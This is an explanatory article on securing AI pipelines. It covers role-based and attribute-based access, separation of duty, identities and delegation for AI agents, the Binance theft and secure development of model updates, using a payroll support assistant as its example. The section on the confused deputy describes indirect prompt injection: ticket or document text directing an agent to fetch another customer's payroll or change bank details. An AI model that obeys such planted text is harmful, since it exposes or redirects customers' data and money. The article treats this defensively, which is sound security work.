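# Security engineering for AI systems: access control, secure development and protection of data shared with vendors

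## What an AI pipeline contains and who can reach it

Security engineering for AI systems protects a machine-learning model, its data and the machines that run it from theft, tampering and misuse. Most of this work is ordinary computer security, such as deciding who may log in to what, writing software with few flaws and monitoring suppliers. Some of it is new, because a model is a file that can carry code and also stores the data it learned from. The work covers the whole AI pipeline, the chain of systems that collects data, trains and tests a model, stores it and serves it to users.

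Security guides divide this chain differently. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, part of a 2026 guide from the American research institute, has four stages: design, develop, deploy and operate. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint paper by the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, has six, taken from a framework by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The number of stages matters little. Following one dataset from start to finish makes it easier to see what needs protecting.

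### From support ticket to log

Suppose a company that sells payroll software to small businesses wants an assistant that answers support questions. It has several years of customer tickets and has downloaded an open-weight model, which is a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers learned in training). Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The company plans to fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on a small set of its own tickets paired with good replies.

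Every night a scheduled job copies new tickets out of the helpdesk system. The job runs under a service account, which is an identity for a program instead of a person. It logs in with a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system. Programmers also call a credential a secret when software stores it. The tickets contain names, salaries, bank details and sometimes a password that a customer pasted in while asking for help. The job's credential may well give access to every ticket, including tickets the project doesn't need. The helpdesk system probably belongs to a vendor, an outside company that receives an organisation's data or access to provide a service.

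Next, the company's support staff label some of the tickets to mark which old replies were good, and a contracting firm labels the rest. An AI agent, a program in which a model opens files and runs commands by itself, sorts the tickets by topic. Anyone who can change the labels can change what the assistant learns, and anyone who labels a ticket has to read it. The contracting firm is another vendor. If it keeps its files with a cloud host, that host is a subprocessor, a company that a vendor engages to handle its customer's personal data.

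The tickets and labels then go into cloud storage, and the organisation ends up with several copies of the data. These include the raw export, a version with the names masked, a training set, a test set, and quite possibly a sample on an engineer's laptop. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the NIST guidance on building models (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), recommends keeping sensitive data only in environments that the organisation has approved, which would rule out the laptop. NSA also recommends recording provenance, a checkable record of where a dataset came from and what anyone has done to it. The agencies want that record in a signed ledger that accepts additions but no edits, so that no single party can alter the data unnoticed.

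The training job reads the tickets, loads the downloaded model and a stack of public software libraries, and runs on rented processors. It periodically writes a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights from which it can resume after a crash. The last checkpoint is about as useful to a thief as the final weights, so securing only the final file protects little. Attackers may also target the processors, and RAND lists hijacked computing capacity among the risks. Machine-learning engineers, the cloud provider's administrators and perhaps a coding agent that restarts failed runs have access to this stage. The training job's service account can read all the tickets and write the weights, so its credential is probably the most dangerous one in the pipeline to lose.

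The company evaluates the result on tickets it held back from training. These contain the same kind of customer data as the rest, which is easy to forget once the files are named "test". If the engineers use another company's model to grade the answers, they send ticket text to one more vendor.

A version that passes goes into the model registry, the catalogue from which the live system fetches its model. Write access matters more here than read access, because a person who can replace one entry can replace the assistant for every customer at once. Booth, Souppaya and their co-authors therefore recommend continuously monitoring the registry for changes and signing files, which means attaching a cryptographic mark that shows who issued a file and that it has not changed since.

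Serving opens the pipeline to the public. For each question, the serving system assembles a prompt from the company's standing instructions, the customer's words and any text it has looked up, such as a help page or the customer's account record. This use of documents fetched at the time of the question is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Because it retrieves account records, the serving system holds a credential for the account database.

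Finally, the system logs prompts and replies for debugging and billing, and an outside monitoring service may receive a copy. The best transcripts often become examples for the next round of fine-tuning. NSA asks for the same security standards for such user feedback as for training data. This example shows why, since the pasted password can re-enter the pipeline through fine-tuning.

By now five outside companies have handled ticket text (the helpdesk vendor, the labelling firm, the cloud provider, the owner of the grading model and the monitoring service), and each may have suppliers of its own. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes breaches involving several linked suppliers. Intruders took secrets and billing data from the AI infrastructure company Fireworks, then came back through a cloud provider that hosted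 its development machines and took datasets. The breaches affected some customers of Notion, which used Fireworks inside its own product. Contracts and data-protection law determine what companies linked in this way owe one another.

### The working vocabulary

A person or program must pass two separate checks to reach any of these assets. The first is authentication, which NIST defines as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. The second is authorisation, which determines what that identity may do; NIST's *authorization* entry refers to access privileges granted to a user, program or process. The nightly job authenticates with its key, and its authorisation lets it read tickets but not delete them. Authentication fails if a thief uses the key to pass as the job, while overly broad permissions can cause damage even when every identity is genuine.

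Security practitioners sort possible harms into three categories, which OpenSSF's *CIA Triad* takes from NIST. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who have no right to see it, integrity means guarding it against improper change or destruction, and availability means that people can get it promptly and reliably when they need it. A measure that improves one may do nothing for another, or make it worse. For example, an extra backup of the ticket archive improves availability but weakens confidentiality, because it gives an attacker another copy to steal.

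Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. NIST's *least privilege* entry covers processes acting on behalf of users, which matters in a pipeline where jobs and agents do most of the reading. Under this rule, the labelling firm would see only the tickets in its current batch and have no login to the helpdesk. Organisations usually apply least privilege through role-based access control, which attaches permissions to roles and assigns people to those roles. RAND lists access control as a task at all four of its stages, but lists monitoring of the running system only from deployment onward.

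A secure development lifecycle builds security tasks into every stage of making and maintaining software, from design to repair. In the NIST draft *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) observe that few descriptions of how to develop software cover security in detail, so organisations have to add it. They also argue that the earlier a team addresses a security issue, the less effort it takes to reach the same level of protection. For example, if the payroll company decides at the design stage that bank details never leave the helpdesk, it only has to add a filter, but if it decides this after training, it has to train again.

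### Where a model differs from ordinary software

Everything so far would apply, with small changes, to any company that processes customer records. Three properties of models and their data make the usual defences less adequate than they seem.

Data files in an AI pipeline can run code, so the usual habit of treating programs as dangerous and data as mostly harmless misleads administrators. Booth, Souppaya and their co-authors describe a "blurring of traditional boundaries between system code and system data", and warn that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly, so code hidden in them might run undetected. Some model formats rebuild the model by executing instructions stored in the file, and some datasets come with a script that unpacks them. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three flaws in a popular library for image-generating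 models through which a malicious model repository could run code on any machine that loaded it, despite a safeguard meant to prevent this. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion into that company, which hosts public models and datasets, that began when a malicious dataset ran code on a processing machine. At the payroll company, code in the downloaded model would run with the permissions of the training job, which can read every ticket. The list of people with access therefore has to include, in effect, whoever made the files that the job loads.

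A model may also repeat its training data. In the study closest to the support assistant, *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned models on medical and legal conversations containing made-up personal details. They then tested whether someone who knew a person's name could extract that person's email address, city or date of birth. Models fine-tuned on small datasets did leak such details, and even a little background knowledge about the person raised the success rate substantially. The test assumes that the questioner can see the probabilities the model gives to each candidate word, which a customer at a chat window normally cannot, so the result applies more to engineers and vendors with deeper access than to the general public.

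Results on real records are more mixed. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) used 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries in a task where patients' and doctors' names appeared in the input but had no bearing on the desired output. The researchers gave each model the text before a name, plus the name's first letter, and counted correct completions. A Llama model with one billion weights got 91 right after fine-tuning, against 25 before, but the number of distinct names was 15 both times. In a Llama model eight times the size, correct completions fell from 83 to 48. The correct completions before fine-tuning are presumably lucky guesses at common names. How often a name occurred in the data explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often it came out, so deleting the most frequent names would not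 reliably prevent leakage. According to the survey of earlier work in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026), more elaborate defences can reduce leakage from fine-tuned models without necessarily ending it, and information may stay recoverable even when a system blocks word-for-word repetition.

Access control is difficult here because the weights contain no record of who had permission to see what. A ticket system can check each request against the ticket's own permissions, but training blends all the tickets into one set of numbers without those permissions. The official advice is to apply the data's access restrictions to the model. NSA says that the output of an AI system should in general have the same classification as its input. Booth, Souppaya et al. recommend that organisations track models trained on sensitive data and decide whether to limit their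 use to people who already have access to that data. Applied strictly, this would rule out the support assistant, since no customer has a right to read other customers' tickets. The company has to remove personal details before training or accept some risk that the model will reveal them.

The remaining difference is how much value is stored in one place. A large training run uses data, skilled work and a great deal of computing, and produces one or a few files that anyone with read access can copy. RAND calls the weights the "core intellectual property and operational logic" of the systems that use them. The harm from a theft depends on where the weights came from. A developer that trained its model from scratch could lose most of its investment in one download. The payroll company fine-tuned a public model, so a thief would save little computing by stealing it, and the most serious loss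 would be any customer information the fine-tuned copy retains.

Tampering is harder to spot in weights than in source code, because a reviewer can read code changes line by line, while a changed weight is one number among billions. NIST's 2024 guidance says that ordinary version tracking works for the code that defines a model but is limited for the weights, which exist only after training. It recommends giving people and programs only indirect access to the weights, through a service that answers requests without releasing the file, and suggests considering a ban on all direct human access.

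The table sets out the assets of the example pipeline. Most of the defences come from the guidance by NIST, NSA and RAND.

| Asset | Harm from theft | Harm from tampering | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw tickets and test sets | Exposure of customers' personal data | Faulty or planted behaviour; misleading test results | Least privilege, encryption, provenance records |
| Labels | Slight, unless they quote the tickets | The assistant learns wrong answers | Signed revisions |
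| Checkpoints and final weights | A working copy in other hands; possible leakage of training data | Changed behaviour for every user | Indirect access only, encryption, signing |
| Registry entries | Knowledge of which versions are live | Replacement of the approved model | Few writers, monitoring of changes |
| Prompts and transcripts | Exposure of whatever customers typed | Corrupted evidence and later training data | Same classification as the input, secure deletion |
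| Credentials | Access to everything the identity can reach | Lockout of the rightful user | Narrow permissions, replacement after exposure, searches for unencrypted secrets |
| Computing capacity | Large bills for someone else's jobs | Exposure of all data on the machine | Isolation, monitoring of use |

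## Role-based access for staff, automated jobs and AI agents

The simplest way to enforce least privilege is an access control list, which records which users may open each file or table. A company of five can manage with lists, but at the payroll company people join, leave and change jobs every month, and each time an administrator has to find every list that names that person. With role-based access control (RBAC), the administrator only has to change that person's roles.

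David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn of NIST described role-based access control in 1992. In 1996, Ravi Sandhu and three co-authors published a family of models, ranging from a basic model to versions with role hierarchies and constraints. Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn proposed a unified model in 2000, which became the basis of an American standard in 2004.

### Users, roles and permissions

The notation here roughly follows Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HoneyBee*, a paper on document search that respects roles. There is a set of users $U$, a set of roles $R$ and a set of objects $D$, such as datasets and model files. The user assignment $UA$ lists the roles that each user holds, and the permission assignment $PA$ lists the objects that each role opens. A user's access is the union over the roles held:

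$$acc(u) = \bigcup_{r \in UA(u)} PA(r)$$

An administrator finds out what an engineer can access by looking up her roles and combining what each role gives access to. Real systems also distinguish reading an object from changing or deleting it. The formula still holds if each member of $D$ stands for one action on one object, such as "read the ticket archive".

Suppose the company has 200 staff and 5,000 objects, and the only right at issue is the right to read. Access lists for individual users can need 200 × 5,000 = 1,000,000 entries. With ten roles and two roles per person, assigning people to roles takes 200 × 2 = 400 entries, and attaching objects to roles takes at most 10 × 5,000 = 50,000. The total is at most 50,400. Adding a new employee takes two entries, whereas individual lists might have needed thousands.

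The advantage shrinks as the number of roles grows. Each extra role can add 5,000 entries, and at 200 roles the maximum is 1,000,400, slightly more than with no roles. Zhong and colleagues describe typical companies as having tens to hundreds of roles for tens of thousands of users, with role definitions that stay stable while people move in and out of the roles. RBAC suits such organisations, but a research team of twelve in which everyone does something different gains much less from it.

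Under the formula, each new role can only add to a person's access, so someone who changes jobs four times and keeps every role ends up with the access of all five jobs.

Many organisations also let roles inherit from one another. Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, write $r' \le r$ when role $r$ inherits the permissions of $r'$. In the notation used above, the full set for a role is then

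$$A(r) = \bigcup_{r' \le r} PA(r')$$

and a user's access is the union of $A(r)$ over the roles held. Inheritance saves repetition, since a "senior data engineer" role has to list only what it adds to "data engineer". It does harm when the hierarchy copies the organisation chart. In the 20-role organisations that Almheiri and colleagues built for their experiments, the chief executive sits at the top and inherits everyone's permissions. At the payroll company this rule would make the chief executive's login the best one to steal, although its owner probably never opens a checkpoint. A hierarchy of tasks, in which a role inherits only what its work requires, avoids the problem.

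### Separation of duty

Imagine that an engineer called Dana joined the payroll company to prepare data and later moved to model training, and that nobody removed her old role. The two roles open the following objects:

- data engineer: raw tickets, cleaned tickets
- trainer: cleaned tickets, checkpoints, final weights

A data engineer can see customers' bank details but cannot access the model, while a trainer can change the model but sees only tickets with the personal details masked. Dana holds both roles, so she has access to both the raw customer data and the weights. She, or anyone who stole her login, could train a model on unmasked tickets and take away a file that contains them, without any colleague's involvement.

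Separation of duty is the principle that no one person should control every step of a sensitive process. Accountants used it long before computers, for example by having one clerk approve an invoice and another pay it. In RBAC it takes the form of a constraint on the user assignment, which must hold for every user $u$:

$$|UA(u) \cap \{\text{data engineer}, \text{trainer}\}| \le 1$$

With this rule, the system refuses to make Dana a trainer until she gives up her old role. Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn call this static separation. In the dynamic version, Dana may hold both roles but can activate only one per session. Small teams often need the dynamic version because somebody has to cover for absent colleagues. It is weaker here, since Dana could copy raw tickets in one session and weights in another.

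Both versions of the rule restrict combinations of roles, but the danger comes from one person having access to both raw tickets and weights. If the company later lets incident responders read raw tickets, a trainer who is also an incident responder can access both without breaking the rule. A senior role that inherits from both data engineer and trainer has the same effect. It is safer to also compute $acc(u)$ for every user, including inherited permissions, and raise an alarm if it contains both raw tickets and weights. A script can do this every night for 200 people. Ten roles make only 45 pairs, which someone could check by hand, but there are another 120 combinations of three.

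Automated jobs can also break this constraint. In the company's original pipeline, the training job's service account reads every ticket and writes the weights. Anyone who can edit the job's code can therefore make it copy tickets to a place that trainers can read, which gives Dana her old access back. The company has to separate the jobs as it separated the people. A cleaning job reads raw tickets and writes cleaned ones, and a training job reads only the cleaned tickets and writes the weights. No trainer or data engineer acting alone should be able to change either job's code.

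That last requirement is two-person approval. It applies to a single action, while separation of duty applies to a standing assignment. One person requests the action, a different person with the right role confirms it, and the system records both names. The table gives a possible set of roles for the support assistant, with illustrative periods.

| Role | Permissions | Expiry | Actions that need a second person |
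|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Read raw tickets; write cleaned training and test sets | Raw-ticket access ends after 8 hours, the role after 90 days | Moving raw tickets out of the approved store |
| Trainer | Read cleaned training set; run training; use checkpoints and weights through the training service | 90 days | Changing a job's code; copying weights to another machine |
| Evaluator | Read test sets; question candidate models; write test reports | End of the release cycle | Sending test tickets to another company's model for grading |
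| Release approver | Read test reports; confirm or refuse a registry change; no right to propose one | 90 days | Every release, which a trainer proposes |
| Incident responder | Read system logs; suspend accounts; revoke credentials; restore the previous approved model | 24 hours after the incident opens | Reading raw tickets or transcripts |

Expiry dates help with accumulated roles because access ends unless somebody asks to renew it, so nobody has to remember to remove it. However, they create a stream of renewal requests, which managers may start to approve without reading. Short expiry periods therefore make most sense for the few permissions that could do serious damage, such as reading raw tickets.

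The incident responder can suspend accounts and roll back the model without approval. An unnecessary suspension wastes a few hours' work but is easy to undo, and requiring a second person to approve every emergency action would mostly help an intruder by delaying the response. The responder needs a colleague's consent to read customer data, because a disclosure can't be undone.

Two-person approval of a release has to refer to the exact file, usually through a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if the file does. If the approver sees only a version name and a green tick, a trainer can swap the file after the approver has agreed. The approver should also confirm from a separate device, because otherwise an intruder who controls both colleagues' computers can both request and approve the release.

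### Where roles are too coarse

The labelling firm's staff should see only the tickets in their current batch, only while the contract runs, and never a ticket that contains bank details. A "labeller" role cannot enforce these limits, because it gives everyone who holds it access to the same tickets at any hour and for any reason. The company could create a role for each batch, but creating and deleting roles every week would cancel out the work saved by having few roles.

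Attribute-based access control decides each request by applying a rule to facts about the person, the object and the circumstances. A rule for the labelling firm might permit reading if the ticket's batch number matches the labeller's, the ticket has no "bank details" label, the stated purpose is labelling and the date falls within the contract. The same rule covers every batch, including future ones. Relationship-based access control decides by following links between people and things. A support worker may open a ticket because it belongs to a customer her team looks after, and she loses that access when the customer moves to another team. Zanzibar, a large system of this kind that Google described in 2019, stores permissions as relationships, for example that members of a certain group may edit a certain folder.

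Attribute rules make an access policy harder to review. In plain RBAC, an auditor can find out who can read the raw tickets by looking up which roles grant access to them and who holds those roles. Under attribute rules, access depends on the hour, the purpose and the current labels. Twelve yes-or-no attributes allow 4,096 combinations, so the auditor has to test samples or use software that searches for unwanted cases.

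Using attributes to control access also gives power to whoever sets them. At the payroll company, an AI agent sorts tickets by topic. If the topic determines who may read a ticket, any sorting mistake can let the wrong people read it, and a customer may be able to influence the sorting by choosing the ticket's wording. Purpose is the weakest attribute because the requester usually declares it. Software can check that an open work order matches the declared purpose, but it can't check what the requester does with the data afterwards.

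In 2010, Kuhn, Coyne and Weil proposed a compromise in which roles set the maximum access a person can have and attributes can only reduce it. An auditor can then read the role table in ten minutes and rely on it as an upper limit, even if the attribute rules contain mistakes. This is probably the best arrangement for a company of this size. Its weakness is that when a narrowing rule fails to apply, a person with a broad role keeps access that the rule should have removed.

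### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

So far, the user $u$ has been a person. The formulas also work for programs, but programs use credentials differently. They may need access at any hour and cannot answer a prompt on a phone. AI agents add another difficulty, because nobody knows in advance exactly which files an agent will need.

In February 2026, NIST proposed a demonstration project that would apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The paper is a draft and consists largely of questions to the industry. It excludes RAG systems and agents from untrusted outside sources, so at the payroll company it would cover the sorting agent and the coding agent but not the assistant that looks up help pages. NIST received over 600 formal responses,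 according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference session for November 2026. The session was still about feedback and next steps, so organisations deploying agents have had to work from older standards and their own judgement.

The easiest step is to give every job and agent its own identity. Engineers often run a coding agent under their own login because it requires no setup. The logs then record the agent's actions as the engineer's, and the agent can open everything the engineer can. Booth and colleagues want access systems to distinguish agents from people and to link each action to the non-human identity that took it. Their candidate standards include SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and SCIM, which automates the creation and removal of accounts across systems. Automatic removal matters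 because an agent set up for a trial may still have a working account months later. Booth and colleagues leave open whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task.

The credential should be narrow and short-lived. If the nightly export job uses a key that the company replaces once a year, a thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for six months on average, and it gives access to every ticket. It is safer to keep no permanent key in the job's settings. When the job starts, the platform gives it a cryptographic identity. The job presents this identity to an internal service, which issues a token for reading tickets created since the previous night. The helpdesk system checks the token on each request, and the token expires after an hour. A thief who steals the token can use it for half an hour on average and read only one day's tickets. OAuth, the authorisation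 standard that Booth and colleagues expect to use for agents, defines how services issue and deliver such tokens.

Short token lifetimes protect against copied credentials but do much less against an intruder who stays on the machine, because the intruder can request a new token whenever the job could. Narrow scope helps in both situations, since even a new token gives access only to what the job needs. Short lifetimes also concentrate trust in the service that issues the tokens.

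Least privilege is hard to apply to an AI agent. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish it when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", but they do not answer. Granting everything the agent might need abandons the principle. The alternative is to start with narrow access and let the agent ask for more, with a person approving each request. This works only if requests are rare, because a person who receives one every ten minutes will soon approve them all. At the payroll company, the coding agent that restarts failed training jobs needs permission to read error messages and restart the jobs. It should not be able to edit a job's code, because that would give it the job's access to the training data.

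### Delegation and the confused deputy

Often an agent works on behalf of somebody. A support worker asks a drafting agent to summarise a customer's payroll problem. She may open the accounts of 40 customers, the agent's own role opens all 3,000, and the task concerns one. If the agent uses its own rights, her request can reach 3,000 accounts. If it borrows her login, it can reach 40 and the log shows only her name. A stricter rule allows only what the agent $a$, the user $u$ and the task $t$ all permit:

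$$acc(a, u, t) = acc(a) \cap acc(u) \cap scope(t)$$

The agent can then open one account. The token should name both the agent and the person, so that the log shows who the agent was acting for. Booth and colleagues call this access delegation, and want it used to keep people accountable for what automated systems do on their behalf.

The intersection still leaves a gap for aggregated data, which their paper raises as a question. A manager may be entitled to see every department's total pay and headcount. An agent that combines the two reveals an individual salary wherever a department has only one member. Checks on single objects will not catch this, because each lookup is permitted even though the combined result is not.

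Systems that skip the intersection are open to the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad permissions acts for someone with few. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and users could tell it where to put its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

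A language model is easier to confuse than the compiler because it reads its instructions and its data as a single stream of text, whereas the compiler took a file name from the user in one known place. A customer can write a ticket that tells the agent to fetch another company's payroll. Security researchers call this prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the text reaches the model through a document or web page instead of from the user. If the agent holds a credential for the whole account database, only the model's judgement prevents it from fetching the other company's data.

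The remedy is to have the database control access instead of the model. The agent passes on the customer's own token with each request, and the database checks that token. A fooled agent can still request the other company's payroll, but the database rejects the request. Retrieved documents need the same kind of check.

Limiting an agent to the permissions it shares with its user does not protect her from instructions hidden in what the agent reads. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to tidy up her settings, and a document she uploaded contains an instruction to change the bank account for salaries. The customer has the right to make that change, so the agent is allowed to make it too. Booth and colleagues propose tracking where prompts and other inputs came from and using that record to decide what the agent may do. For example, once the agent has read text from outside the company, a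 rule could block it from changing bank details until the customer confirms the change on a separate screen. They mention an attribute-based standard, Next Generation Access Control, that supports policy changes triggered by such events. These rules would interrupt users more often, since most useful agents read outside text throughout the day.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves took about 6.3 billion dollars from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They reached the funds through staff laptops, a stored token and an internal AI tool, all of which AI developers also have. The FBI and the US Secret Service attribute the theft to a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but North Korea denies it.

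*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the fullest account of Binance's own investigation. In June, Engineer A, who worked on Binance's wallet team, clicked a malicious search ad and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the related credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallet team. In September they used a fake job interview to get another employee, Engineer B, to download an "assignment" that installed hidden malware on his work computer. On 20 October they used B's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of A and a third engineer, C. On A's computer they found a token with permission to deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. On 29 October they logged on to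 C's computer, used A's stolen credentials to deploy a container, and ran a script that began emptying wallets.

Nobody seems to have stolen the keys that sign transfers. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, gives the cause as access to a service container that could submit withdrawals, and reports no evidence of a leaked private key. If that is right, Binance's systems signed the transfers because the requests came from a trusted program. This is close to the confused deputy pattern, with the wallet service as the deputy.

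The token's scope probably mattered more than its lifetime. If the token had expired after an hour, the attackers would have needed a new one on 29 October, but they controlled A's computer and might well have obtained it. Limiting the token to deploying containers that another team had reviewed and signed would have been a more serious obstacle. Two-person approval might have failed if any two wallet engineers could give it, since the attackers controlled the computers of both A and C. Muncaster also quotes Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, who points to controls on what employees can download and run but concedes that developers' laptops are among the hardest machines to lock down.

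Binance was slow to revoke the attackers' access. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the first wallets lost 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes, and that the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the attack began. Suspending withdrawals did not stop every transfer, and Binance had to devise new procedures for revoking the attackers' authorisations while the theft continued. An organisation can rehearse revocation by cutting off a working service account during a quiet period and timing how long it takes.

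Commentators disagree about how much AI had to do with the hack. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames "vibe coding" (programming by giving instructions to an AI model) because Engineer A was trying to install an AI coding tool when he downloaded the tampered software. The connection is weak, because an advertisement for any popular program would have worked just as well, and Binance caught that intrusion.

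24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as saying after the theft that AI is "making hacking so much easier now". That may be true in general, but no step in Binance's published account required the attackers to have AI, and Zhao has reason to stress how capable they were because they robbed the company he founded.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes nearly the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He lists a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and concludes, "None of it required a model." Segal sees one new element, which is that the attackers used the victim's own AI tool. He too has a product to sell, which monitors video calls for suspicious activity, but his list matches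 the published sequence of events.

Segal has the better case given that sequence, but Binance has not explained how the AI tool helped the attackers get from B's computer to two others. The attackers may have tricked a model with planted instructions, or just used a program that could already run commands on colleagues' machines. If the tool acted with B's rights, B had far too much access for someone outside the wallet team's deployment work. If it acted with its own rights, it was a confused deputy. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool's own rights were at least part of the problem.

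## The secure development lifecycle applied to models

Access rules determine who may change a model or the code around it, but an authorised engineer can still release a bad version. A secure development lifecycle adds checks on the work itself. The usual American reference for those checks is NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a set of practices for organisations that make software. Each practice has an intended result and a list of tasks, and the organisation chooses its own tools.

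### Four groups of practices

NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF)* sorts the practices into four groups. "Prepare the organisation" covers groundwork such as writing security requirements, assigning duties and training staff. At the payroll company, this means somebody writes down that the assistant must never reveal one customer's data to another, and takes responsibility for that rule. "Protect the software" means guarding every component against tampering and unauthorised access, and archiving each release for engineers to examine later.

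"Produce well-secured software" is the largest group. During design, developers consider how someone might attack the product. They also reuse components that others have vetted, review the code, test the finished program and ship it with safe default settings. "Respond to vulnerabilities" covers the flaws that will remain despite these practices. The organisation keeps looking for them after release, fixes them and traces their causes to avoid repeating them in the next version.

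### What NIST added for AI

In July 2024 NIST adapted the framework to AI in SP 800-218A, its guidance on building models by Booth and colleagues. They keep the four groups, add recommendations to most of the existing tasks and introduce six new tasks. Three of these cover training data, weights and monitoring:

- "Protect all training, testing, fine-tuning, and aligning data from unauthorized access and modification."
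- "Protect all model weights and configuration parameter data from unauthorized access and modification."
- "Continuously monitor software execution performance and behavior in software development environments", in order to spot suspicious activity.

All three have high priority. Booth and colleagues recommend storing model weights separately from the training data and adding further measures in proportion to the risk, such as encryption or approval by several people. They also recommend monitoring that sends automatic alerts when activity around a model passes a risk threshold. The remaining new tasks deal with the quality and provenance of data before training.

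Their priorities are not always consistent. They give high priority to planning the response to a flaw, including criteria for returning to an earlier model, but low priority to archiving releases, even though an organisation can only return to a model it has kept.

Booth and colleagues write for model producers, which develop their own models, for system producers, which build software around a model, and for acquirers, which buy the result. They do not assign each task to one of these. They suggest that the parties agree on who does what and how each will show that it has done its part. In the payroll example, the developer of the open-weight model is the model producer, the payroll company is the system producer, and the small businesses that use the assistant are the acquirers. Because NIST counts fine-tuning as model development, the payroll company also has a model producer's duties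 for its own version. A sensible division might look like this:

| Task | Developer of the downloaded model | Payroll company | Its customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect training and test data (PS.1.2) | The original training data | Tickets, labels and test sets | Limit what they paste into tickets |
| Protect weights (PS.1.3) | Integrity of the published files | The fine-tuned copy and its checkpoints | None, since the company runs the model |
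| Monitor development environments (PO.5.3) | Its own training systems | Its own training systems | None |
| Verify acquired components (PW.4.4) | Outside datasets and libraries | The downloaded model | The assistant, as a product |
| Gather reports of flaws (RV.1.1) | Reports from companies that use the model | Reports from customers | Report what they find |

The guidance covers only cybersecurity during development. Booth and colleagues exclude the deployment and operation of AI systems, and refer readers to other NIST documents for privacy, bias and intellectual property.

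### One update, from request to rollback

Suppose the payroll company starts a service for paying freelancers, and the assistant keeps answering their questions as if they were employees. To fix this, the team wants to fine-tune it on 600 new tickets. Most software companies have an automated process, which engineers call DevOps, for turning a proposed change into a live product. A model update can go through the same process.

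An engineer first files a change request that gives the reason for the update, the data to add and the person responsible. A colleague asks what could go wrong, and notices that freelancers' tickets contain tax numbers in a format new to the masking filter. The request is also a dated record of what the team meant to do. Reviewers can compare it with what the team did, but only if it is more specific than "refresh training data".

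Next, a second engineer reviews the changed code, here a new masking rule and a longer training run, and the system records who approved which revision. The most important part of the change is probably the 600 tickets, which a code review does not show, so somebody also has to read a sample of them.

A build service then packages the training code and its libraries on a fresh machine that has no access to tickets or the open internet. The service produces a log, a list of components and a fingerprint of the package. All three can look correct even if intruders control the build machine. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' network-management software while the company was building it, and the company signed the result and sent it to customers.

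The training job runs under its own service account, which has no access to the registry. The job logs hashes of the code, the dataset and the starting weights. With ordinary software, a reviewer can often repeat the build and check that the two files are identical. Training on many processors tends to produce slightly different weights each time, so a repeat run does not easily prove that the weights came from the recorded inputs. Booth and colleagues advise organisations to document which parts of a model secure development practices do not cover, and that documentation should include the link between the recorded inputs and the weights.

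At the evaluation gate, the evaluator asks the candidate about freelancers' pay and also makes 500 attempts to draw out customers' details. The rule is that a single leak blocks the release. The evidence is a test report that carries the candidate's fingerprint. Suppose the candidate passes with no leaks. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of causing a leak, the chance of seeing none in 500 independent attempts is $(1-p)^{500}$. This falls to 5% when

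$$p \approx \frac{3}{500} = 0.6\%$$

Even with a perfect score, the leak rate could therefore be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. If customers ask 2,000 questions a day and leaks are as common as in the test, that could mean up to 12 leaks a day. Lowering that limit to one leak every five days would take 30,000 attempts without a leak. Ordinary customers don't try as hard as testers to cause leaks, so the true rate is probably lower, but a determined attacker will try things that the testers did not think of.

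The release approver then accepts or refuses the exact file named in the test report, and the system records the decision. By this stage everyone expects the update to be released, and an approver who has never refused one may have stopped reading the test reports.

The company at first sends only a small share of questions to the new version, and compares its answers and the complaints about them with those for the old version. The share has to be large enough to reveal faults. At 1% of traffic, the new version answers 20 questions on the first day, and a fault that affects one answer in 200 has only about a 10% chance of appearing among them. At 10% of traffic, the chance is 63%. Some faults also appear only at certain times of year, so a mistake about year-end tax forms may not surface until January.

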